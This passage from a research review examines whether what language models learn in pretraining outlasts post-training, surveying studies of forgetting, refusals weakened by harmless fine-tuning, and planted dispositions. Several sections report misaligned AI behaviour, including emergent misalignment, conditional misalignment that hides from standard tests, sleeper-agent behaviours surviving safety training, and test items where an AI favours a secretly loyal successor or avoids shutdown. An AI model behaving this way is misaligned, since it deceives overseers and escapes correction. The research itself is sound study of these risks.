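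This may not carry over to other settings. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments in which forgetting increased as a task similar to the first moved later in a sequence of otherwise dissimilar tasks, which suggests keeping similar tasks together. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) notes that randomizing the order is known to reduce forgetting. There seems to be no general rule yet for which order is best.

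### Recency in language models

Some of the cleanest evidence that recent training has more influence comes from pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages from books, invented biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, and in some runs they confined the insertions to one quarter of training. The final model had not memorized the insertions when they came only in the first quarter, but when they came only in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with them spread over the whole run. The insertions were equally concentrated in the first-quarter and last-quarter runs, so concentration cannot explain the difference between those two models.

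This forgetting happened within stage 1, so a model can lose text from early in pretraining before post-training begins. Through stages 2 and 3, the model keeps what it still had at the end of pretraining, and a large share of its memorized text may come from the later parts of the corpus.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested whether forgetting depends more on the old learning or on the new. Each run taught a model one fact and then ten more. The training text for a fact was either a single statement repeated many times or a set of varied examples. The table gives the model's accuracy on the first fact after it had learned the other ten.

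| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| **First fact repeated** | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| **First fact varied** | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The training method for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while the method for the first fact made almost none. This supports the idea that later training decides what survives, but it counts against premise 4. Ten rounds of interference did far more damage with one kind of training text than with the other, so the number of rounds alone doesn't determine the damage.

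One can also write down how the effect of a single example fades. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, considered what would happen to the final model if one example had been missing from the one step that used it. If that step was step $s$ of $T$, the change in the loss on a test example is approximately

$$\alpha_s\; g_{\text{test}} \cdot \Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \alpha_k H_k)\Big]\, g_s .$$

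Here $g_s$ is the gradient of the missing example, $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test example at the end of training, $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $k$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Every later step adds one factor to the product, which is $1 - \alpha h$ along a direction with curvature $h$. If $\alpha h$ is 0.001, about 37% of the effect is left after 1,000 steps, and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The effect of an earlier example is multiplied by more factors, which is premise 3 in mathematical form. But along a flat direction, where $h$ is close to zero, the effect can last indefinitely.

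Wang and colleagues measured this influence in a model with 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout pretraining. For most of the run, later examples influenced the final model more than earlier ones. The exception was the first part of training, less than 4% of the run, when influence was exceptionally high. Gradients were large at first, then shrank quickly, so later training did less to erase the early effects.

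They also warn against treating a loss of influence as forgetting. An example's influence falls most when similar examples come later, since those would have taught the model the same thing. A model may still know a fact well even though the first document that mentioned it no longer makes any difference. The distinction matters for pretraining, where the same facts and patterns recur often.

### Reading the order of training from activations

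Models also retain a trace of the order in which they were trained on data. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up one, so that the model would know nothing about the names from pretraining. They split the people into six groups and trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on one group after another. Then they asked it a new question about each made-up name and recorded its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text.

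The average activations for the six groups fell along a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier, trained on some of the people in the first and last groups, assigned the remaining people to the correct group about 90% of the time. After some extra training, the model itself could identify which of two stages a name came from with about 80% accuracy.

A group's position along the line depended mostly on when the model was last trained on it. After more training on one of the older groups, that group's average moved to the recent end. The amount of training mattered too, since 15 passes through a group moved its average further than the usual five.

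Recency doesn't explain everything Krasheninnikov and colleagues found. They trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups shuffled together, so that every group was equally recent. The classifier could still tell the first group from the last 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The difference remained after they controlled for the model's confidence and the size of its activations, and they don't know what produces it.

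This is indirect evidence for the recency argument, because a record of when the model learned something is different from better recall of recent things. It does show that later training can leave traces of earlier training in place. In one view of the activations, the group the model learned about first looked just like people it had never seen, but another view separated them clearly. The models were small, and the data was artificial.

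### Early learning that survives

Premise 4 fails even within pretraining. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied text that Pythia models could recite word for word. It separated passages that occurred more than five times in the training data from those that occurred five times or fewer. At each checkpoint, the researchers simulated a training step and split its effect on a passage into three factors: the size of the update, the sensitivity of the passage's loss to changes in the weights, and the alignment between the direction of the update and the direction in which that loss changes fastest.

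For the frequent passages, the alignment with updates from other training data was negative, so those updates kept overwriting the passages and the model needed the repetitions to retain them. For the rare passages, the alignment was close to zero. Updates from other data were nearly at right angles to the directions that mattered for those passages, so the model could retain them without further training on them.

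Low interference alone does not make a model memorize a passage. Rare passages that the model did not memorize also had an alignment near zero, but the memorized ones responded more strongly to their own training updates. There were only 32 passages of each kind, and the simulated steps left out part of the real training algorithm, but the results still show how much overlap can vary between passages in a single corpus.

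Opinions can also survive later training. *Value Drifts* (2025) applied supervised fine-tuning to a Llama model on chatbot conversations, followed by preference tuning on one of two popular datasets, and measured the model's stances on topics such as abortion. Three methods of preference tuning all left these stances largely as supervised fine-tuning had set them. However, both steps belong to stage 2, and the test may not be demanding, because the preference data may have contained little that pushed the model towards different stances.

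Some findings that look like primacy may arise only because older facts appeared in more documents. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four models on facts that change over time. At rates of about 4% to 10%, the models preferred an outdated answer even though they could produce the newer one when the prompt indicated a date. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so the models did not necessarily learn the older facts first.

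Performance on old material doesn't always decline steadily, either. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes language models trained repeatedly on a set of documents in the same order. The loss on a document rose as training moved on to others, but began to fall before the document appeared again. If only recency mattered, the loss would have been highest just before the document's next turn. The three-task example shows how training on one thing can restore performance on another, but it doesn't explain why the recovery is timed to the cycle.

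Which part of pretraining matters most also depends on how influence is measured. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured how far each example moved the weights towards their final values. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the contribution was highest at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and lower at both ends. Near the end of training, 8% to 10% of examples moved the weights away from their final values. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found more influence at the beginning and end of pretraining. The two results are compatible because the size of a change in the weights doesn't determine its effect on the loss.

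### Early learning that limits what comes later

"Primacy" can mean that a model retains what it learned from its early data, or that the early data limits what it can learn later. Either effect can occur without the other.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that early training can hold a network back even after the network has forgotten the material. They trained small image classifiers on pictures with random labels, which the networks could only memorize, and then for four times as long mainly on correctly labelled pictures. Narrow networks trained this way ended up worse at the real task than narrow networks given correct labels from the start, but in wide networks the gap almost disappeared. By the end, accuracy on the original random labels was low, which showed that the networks had forgotten them.

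The wider networks also reused fewer of the units that had been most active in the first phase. Harwani and Zheng suggest that small networks have to repurpose units already in use from early training, which gets harder as training goes on, and that large networks can use other units.

They found a similar pattern in language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Each model spent the first half of training on English or on something else (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, all the models trained on a mixture that was 75% English. Those that hadn't started with English finished with a higher loss on English text.

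This comparison is less convincing than the one with images. The models that started with English spent 87.5% of their training steps on it, while the others spent only 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was long enough for training to largely converge, in which case the extra training should matter little. But the largest model was trained on only about 0.7 billion bytes of text in each half, less than one byte per weight, so it probably had much left to learn. The image networks trained for much longer relative to their size, and the wide ones showed almost no gap despite having the same difference in training as the narrow ones.

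Larger models also seem to be less affected by the order of training data in general. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by features of the vocabulary. Sorting made training more stable in the smallest models, but the differences were smaller at 410 million weights. Sorting also changed when the models saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, so the vocabulary itself may not have caused the differences.

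Even if early training weakens stage 2 learning in large models, that would not explain why they retain what they learned in stage 1. The random-label results show that early training can have a lasting effect on a network even after it has forgotten the training data.

### Older memories in people

The most recent learning doesn't always dominate in human memory either. In 1897 the psychologist Adolf Jost proposed two laws about pairs of memories that are equally strong but differ in age. The first is that the older memory gains more from a new repetition. The second, usually known as Jost's law, is that the older memory fades more slowly (both quoted in Alin, 1997, *The Memory Laws of Jost*).

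Jost's evidence was thin. He used one or two people per experiment, and he based the second law on earlier results by Hermann Ebbinghaus. Alin points out that the memories in those results were probably not equally strong. Later work has partly supported Jost. A 1941 study with 15 people confirmed the first law on all five measures of memory and the second law in at least one comparison.

According to Ribot's law, which the French psychologist Théodule Ribot described in 1881, brain damage tends to impair recent memories more than older ones. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, argues that the two laws have a common explanation. Memories may consolidate, becoming more resistant to brain damage and to interference from new learning as they age.

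The evidence on interference is mixed. Wixted cites a 1977 review of experiments in which people learned one list of pairs and later a conflicting one, the design that McCloskey and Cohen borrowed for their network. In nearly all of those experiments, learning the second list soon after the first did no more harm to memory of the first than learning it later. Wixted argues that people in these studies were mentally active throughout, and that learning the second list soon after the first does more harm when people otherwise rest.

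Language models resemble human memory in that stage 3 also seems to remove the newer learning first. But Jost's law applies to equally strong memories, which pretraining and post-training don't leave, and fine-tuning differs from brain damage. Theories of human memory also often involve more than one store. In Murre, Chessa and Meeter (2013), *A Mathematical Model of Forgetting and Amnesia*, memories weaken in one store while the brain builds up copies in more permanent ones. An ordinary language model has a single set of weights and no process that moves learning to a more permanent store.

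A network could still show something like Jost's second law without consolidation, because effects along steep directions fade faster than effects along flat ones. Suppose that what a network learned has two equal parts, one that halves in strength every 100 steps and another that halves every 10,000 steps. The network loses about 25% of the total in the first 100 steps, but less than 1% of what remains between steps 1,000 and 1,100. By then the first part is almost gone, and the rest lies along flat directions that later training hardly changes.

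## Evidence that pretraining outlasts post-training

The asymmetry, as people usually describe it, combines three claims:

1. Stage 3 damages what a model learned in stage 2 more than what it learned in stage 1.
2. Dispositions that a model picked up in stage 1 survive stage 2.
3. Stage 3 moves the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, and not towards something new.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, a model could lose most of its post-training in stage 3 and resemble neither of its earlier versions. There is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. Dispositions from pretraining survive stage 2 in some experiments but not in others, and the evidence that models return to pretrained behaviour is limited.

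### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

The best-known evidence is that further training on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models further on popular instruction datasets that contained nothing harmful. Before and after, they gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. A small amount of openly harmful training data did far more damage than any of the harmless datasets.

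Later work found the same effect in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on grade-school math problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to three models that accept audio. In the worst case, the success rate of attempts to get around safety training rose from below 10% to 87%, but the researchers used a filter to select the harmless audio for that test, so the figure isn't typical. The two text models are small and date from 2024, so the largest current models may behave differently.

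These results show that stage 3 damages one thing that stage 2 taught. The claim that pretraining outlasts post-training also requires stage 1 learning to survive better, and most studies of refusals measure that only in passing. Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models were still capable on harmless tasks, and slightly better at some. But answering a user's question in a conversation is largely a product of stage 2, so the fine-tuning had weakened the tendency to refuse while leaving much of the rest of post-training in place.

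Refusals may have weakened because of what the data contained. Qi and colleagues suggest two causes, catastrophic forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. In instruction datasets, the assistant fulfils almost every request, and mathematics problems always get an answer. Harmful and harmless requests are alike in many ways, so their gradients probably overlap a good deal. This data would then act like the third target of +1 in the three-task example and weaken refusals whichever stage had taught them.

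Refusals may also be easier to disrupt than to erase. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disturbs a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to a refusal. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to recover.

### Knowledge removed before or after pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the stages more directly. The researchers tried two ways of producing models that lacked knowledge of certain areas of biology with potential for misuse. They trained each model, which had 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out documents on the subject, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. For others, they left the data unfiltered and then applied circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing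 of text on a chosen subject. Both methods greatly reduced scores on a test of related knowledge.

They then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained the knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The comparison is lopsided, because a model that never learned a fact has nothing to recover, and general Wikipedia text is unlikely to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also ran a harder test, training the models on up to 300 million tokens about the subject itself. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier post-training safeguards. But this result shows how long a gap in knowledge lasts, which is little evidence of how well a model keeps what it did learn in stage 1. The models with circuit breaking are better evidence of that, because their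 knowledge from pretraining survived a deliberate attempt to suppress it, and unrelated training brought it back.

The models in these experiments had no instruction tuning, so circuit breaking was the only post-training they received. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works as well for dispositions. They tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to comply with a harmful request.

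### Dispositions planted in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had the ordinary data, and another had the same data without most documents that mention AI. Two more had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

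They wrote 4,174 questions, with the help of another language model, to measure misalignment, which here means a tendency to act against the intentions of the people an AI is supposed to serve. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action always has some appeal, such as more resources or protection from being shut down. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

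On questions the documents covered, the ordinary pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. On the other questions, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model had learned more than the right answers for particular situations. Documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered and making no difference on the rest.

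All the models then went through the same stage 2, which was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of extra pretraining. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The last column is for post-trained models with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) stating that the model is an AI assistant.

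| Pretraining data | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 2, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 |
| Good behaviour, at the end only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
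| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Bad behaviour, at the end only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

The effect of training on good behaviour throughout pretraining shrank in stage 2 but clearly survived. The gap between the model trained this way and the ordinary one was 35.5 points after stage 1 and 21.7 after stage 2. With the system prompt, the gap after stage 2 was 28.6 points. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with stage 1, because the questions for the pretrained models also began by stating that the model was an AI.

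This dampening is a recency effect. Every model went through the same stage 2, which made these two more alike, as expected if later training partly overrides earlier training. It even made the better-behaved model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in content, since the safety examples in stage 2 were mostly about people misusing a model, while the synthetic documents were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. If they are right, the planted disposition survived only a fairly mild test, because stage 2 hardly addressed it.

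Recency also mattered within stage 1. Half a billion tokens of synthetic documents at the end changed the pretrained models more than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout the stage did.

One planted disposition did not survive at all. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining ended stage 2 at 26.9%, below the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. That doesn't explain why the same kind of documents left models at about 45% when they were introduced late, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear explanation for several of these patterns.

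Each kind of data had only one training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. On personality tests for traits such as narcissism, post-training removed most of the differences between the models. A model can also reach a low rate without planted data. The standard 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model scored 15.2% on the same questions without a system prompt, though it had over ten times as much pretraining data and a fuller stage 2.

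### When later training contradicts the disposition

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a harder test of planted dispositions. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which allocates work by fairness rules that ignore cost, or choose the cheapest crew. Before instruction tuning, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. After instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the correct one under the charter.

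When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The planted disposition had therefore survived instruction tuning and determined how the model interpreted ambiguous examples. When Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The opposite change had less effect on a model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers, reducing its preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

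This is strong evidence against any general rule that earlier training wins. The result is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples gave no reason to prefer either motive, so all the evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive to follow favored the same one. Both versions of the charter model continued to describe and endorse the charter in conversation at about the same rate, so the later training had changed the model's choices without removing its knowledge of the rules.

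The training method also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, the charter version of another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, followed the charter 34 points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

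Research by AI companies is also divided. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study from Anthropic in which the effects of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and one from OpenAI in which the effects tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning.

Post-training also overrides dispositions that nobody deliberately trained into the model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how models and people behave in a large collection of psychology experiments. Post-training made the models behave less like people in every area tested, and the gap was wider in newer generations of models. One explanation the paper suggests is that pretrained models may pick up human biases and shortcuts from text, which training for correct reasoning then overwrites.

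### Return or ordinary damage

A fall in scores is weak evidence that a model is returning to its pretrained behaviour. In the experiment with 5,000 news-style passages, stage 2 had raised all seven scores, so almost any damage to the model would have brought them closer to their pretrained values. A better test would measure something that stage 2 had made worse, so that a return to pretrained behaviour would be an improvement. One candidate is how closely models resemble people in psychology experiments. If fine-tuning on unrelated data made a post-trained model more human-like again, general damage would not easily explain the change.

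A model that stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning hasn't necessarily returned to its pretrained behaviour, either. Given a harmful request, a pretrained model may simply continue the text, perhaps with more questions. The fine-tuned models of Qi and colleagues gave fluent, direct answers, as a chat assistant would. They had moved towards pretrained behaviour only in that they no longer refused.

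Tice and colleagues tested whether further training would return their own models to the rates of misaligned choices they had before stage 2. Stage 2 had lowered the rate for the ordinary model and raised it for the model trained on documents about good behaviour, so a return would have been easy to recognize because the two rates would have moved in opposite directions. The team then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, at the same peak learning rate as supervised fine-tuning. The rates generally stayed where stage 2 had left them. This conflicts with the rebound that the elasticity theory predicts and that its proponents reported in their own experiments.

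However, stage 3 rehearsed some of what stage 2 had taught, which should have reduced forgetting. The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in both midtraining and stage 2, and the Python examples came from the Olmo 3 post-training data. The result shows that a return isn't inevitable, but one could still happen with less familiar data.

Stage 3 can also produce behaviour unlike that seen after either earlier stage. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their post-trained models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and all four became broadly misaligned. One of them was the model pretrained with documents about good behaviour, which had a low rate of misaligned choices after both pretraining and post-training. Because the fine-tuning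 data taught bad behaviour directly, this result is weak evidence about harmless fine-tuning, but it does show that further fine-tuning does not always return a model to its pretrained behaviour.

### Late learning that lasts

Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that some behaviours taught to a model after pretraining can survive later safety training. More recent work suggests that this can happen unintentionally and that ordinary tests may miss it.

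Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the second round, the models could appear well behaved on the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the coding data, even after all 10,000 examples. A related experiment mixed the two kinds of data in a single round. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31% of the time when it had to use a code-like format, and at most about 2% of the time otherwise.

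*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2025, in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat, but it kept misbehaving in agentic tasks.

In both cases, later training changed behaviour mainly in the situations it covered. The interference formula predicts this if prompts in other contexts overlap little with the new data. A behaviour may therefore seem to have disappeared only because the test omitted the context where it survives.

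### Differences between the stages

Pretraining and post-training differ in several ways besides their order, and any of these differences could make one look more durable than the other.

- Stage 1 involves far more training than stage 2, at higher learning rates, as in the Olmo 3 recipe. In the models of Tice and colleagues, even the documents planted throughout pretraining came to more tokens than the 4 billion used in supervised fine-tuning.
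- The training objectives differ too, and the dispatcher experiment shows that the choice of method can change how much earlier training counts.
- The stages teach different things. Almost any later text rehearses the command of language that comes from stage 1, but later data may never rehearse the dispositions and answer formats that come from stage 2, or may contradict them.
- Researchers test the two stages with different thoroughness. Tests of stage 2 aim at the behaviour that it was supposed to install. Tests of stage 1 sample a tiny part of what a model knows, usually well-known facts, so they can miss losses elsewhere.

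A fair comparison would teach the same material to one copy of a model in stage 1 and to another in stage 2, with the same number of tokens, learning rate and loss. Feng and colleagues come close to this by moving a fixed amount of data between the two stages. Just before stage 3, both copies should score equally on the material, both in accuracy and in the probability they assign to the right answers. They should then go through the same stage 3 and take the same tests, including some with prompts that resemble the original training data. The experiment would need several runs, and more than one kind of material because facts and refusals may not behave alike.

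To test whether the model returns to its pretrained behaviour, researchers would need another control, a copy of the pretrained model that skips stage 2 and goes straight to stage 3. If stage 3 undoes post-training, the fully trained model's answers should become more and more like this control's, including on questions where stage 2 made the model worse.

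## When pretraining itself is forgotten

Pretraining may need no special protection to outlast later training. Later training is usually brief, takes small steps and uses text that resembles the pretraining data, and classical theory predicts little forgetting under those conditions. If this explanation is right, the theory needs no revision, and a model should forget its pretraining once later training is long enough, takes large enough steps or uses unfamiliar enough text. Experiments largely support this prediction. It is less clear whether the same explanation covers why stage 2 is forgotten more than stage 1, since both are followed by the same stage 3.

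### How much released models forget

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after further training, on 12 public benchmarks divided into about 100 subject areas. They measured how often answers went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. They call a rate below 10% low forgetting, 10% to 20% moderate, and above 20% high.

Most forgetting was low or moderate. After instruction tuning, forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while models correctly answered many mathematics questions they had previously got wrong. Training pretrained models to reason had similar effects, with larger gains but high forgetting on culture. Extra pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting across all subjects. Larger models generally forgot less.

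Even moderate forgetting can be a serious loss. The model in the earlier example scored 60% but knew only about 47% of the answers. If it forgot 15% of all the answers, it would lose nearly a third of what it knew.

Studies of continual learning, in which researchers train a model on a series of tasks, tend to report much worse forgetting. Harmon and colleagues rate forgetting as high in seven of ten earlier studies of language models. More recently, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points.

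Inconsistent labelling probably contributes to the gap. Harmon and colleagues list a drop of about 10 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as high forgetting in an earlier study, but call 10% to 20% moderate in their own results. The gap probably also exists because many continual-learning scores don't measure pretraining at all. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a backward transfer of −13.93 points on TRACE, a standard sequence of tasks. That figure measures lost performance on tasks learned earlier in the sequence, which is closer to losing stage 2 than stage 1.

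Forgetting also depends on the training data. Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in the OpenThinker models, which were trained on data from several domains, and consistently high forgetting in the OpenCodeReasoner models, whose data was much narrower. Some of the latter was a formatting problem, because the models answered with a number when the question asked for the letter of an option.

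The learning rate can make an even bigger difference. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model to label parts of speech. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, twenty times the rate for supervised fine-tuning in the Olmo 3 recipe, the model lost its general abilities within a few steps. At 10⁻⁴, it avoided severe forgetting but failed to learn the task.

Developers are also unlikely to release a model that has lost its general abilities, so a survey of released models shows what careful training can achieve. The deflationary view is consistent with both the survey's results and those of many continual-learning experiments, which train models without such care.

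### Losses that accuracy misses

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that tests of knowledge don't detect. They took seven finished chat models with up to 80 billion weights and trained them further on a mixture of general data and legal or medical data, so their experiments belong to stage 3. They used 28 benchmarks to measure what the models could do, how they behaved by default, and how reliably they followed instructions.

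An 80-billion-weight Qwen model's performance across languages fell by 16.4% after legal training, even though its scores on the usual tests rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions. The table shows each model family's average change from the original models after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
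|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and basic skills | stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Coverage of what the answer should include | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting such as bullets and tables | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Default behaviour, which comes largely from stage 2, changed more than knowledge did, as the asymmetry would suggest. But a 36% cut in answer length can't be compared directly with a 4% cut in accuracy, and the models may simply have learned to give shorter answers from the new data. Performance across languages was a large exception, falling by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models even though a model learns most of its languages in stage 1.

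Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal mixture with general instruction data of the same size, which made less difference than one might expect. Some abilities survived better and others worse. Unlike Harmon and colleagues, they found no consistent benefit from larger models.

### Replay and spare capacity

If forgetting depends on the conditions of training, we should be able to prevent it by changing those conditions. The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes earlier data, or a substitute for it, into later training.

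The earlier two-weight network, which had to output 1 for the old input (1, 1) and 0 for the new input (1, 0), shows how replay works. One step on the new example lowers the first weight from 0.5 to 0.45, which lowers the old output from 1 to 0.95. A step on the old example would have had no effect before this, because its output was correct, but now it raises both weights by 0.005 to reduce the error of 0.05. Alternating between the two examples eventually brings the weights to 0 and 1, which fit both. Training on the new example alone would never reach these weights, because it doesn't change the second one.

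A small amount of replay can greatly reduce forgetting. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replaying the model's own answers to earlier tasks improved backward transfer from −13.93 to −2.29 with a replay budget of 1%, and to −0.65 with 10%.

A language model can also write its own replay data, since it has learned to produce text like its training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* uses such text to hold the model's predictions in place. During training on new data, it adds a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions, $p$, and the current ones, $q$:

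$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $y$. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the current one gives each 50%, it is about 0.37.

The penalty works only if the model has room for the new material. To show this, the researchers pretrained two models with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and then trained both on Spanish with the penalty. The briefly pretrained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the other could improve at one only by losing some of the other. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, presumably because they had more capacity left. (Harwani and Zheng likewise found that wide networks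 recovered better from a bad start.)

This counts against the idea that pretraining lasts because there was so much of it. For a model of fixed size, more pretraining leaves less spare capacity and makes forgetting worse. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model was trained on about 850 tokens per weight, far fewer than the saturated model in the experiment, though some small released models were trained on up to 60,000. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, so it is unclear where larger ones run out of capacity.

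Lower learning rates also caused less forgetting when the researchers trained small English models to a fixed loss on Spanish. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. With replay, the models could train quickly at a high rate and still forget little.

A lower learning rate can cause more forgetting, however. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning. After one pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%, but at 1 × 10⁻⁵ it fell to 40.5%. The model also learned less mathematics at the lower rate. Perhaps it lost its old way of answering before it had properly learned the new one, though a second pass at the lower rate barely helped.

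### How longer pretraining makes a model fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on one popular dataset, it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a test of science questions.

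To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions on general text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. More pretraining improved the model but also made it more sensitive to changes in its weights, and past a certain point the harm from this sensitivity was larger than the improvement.

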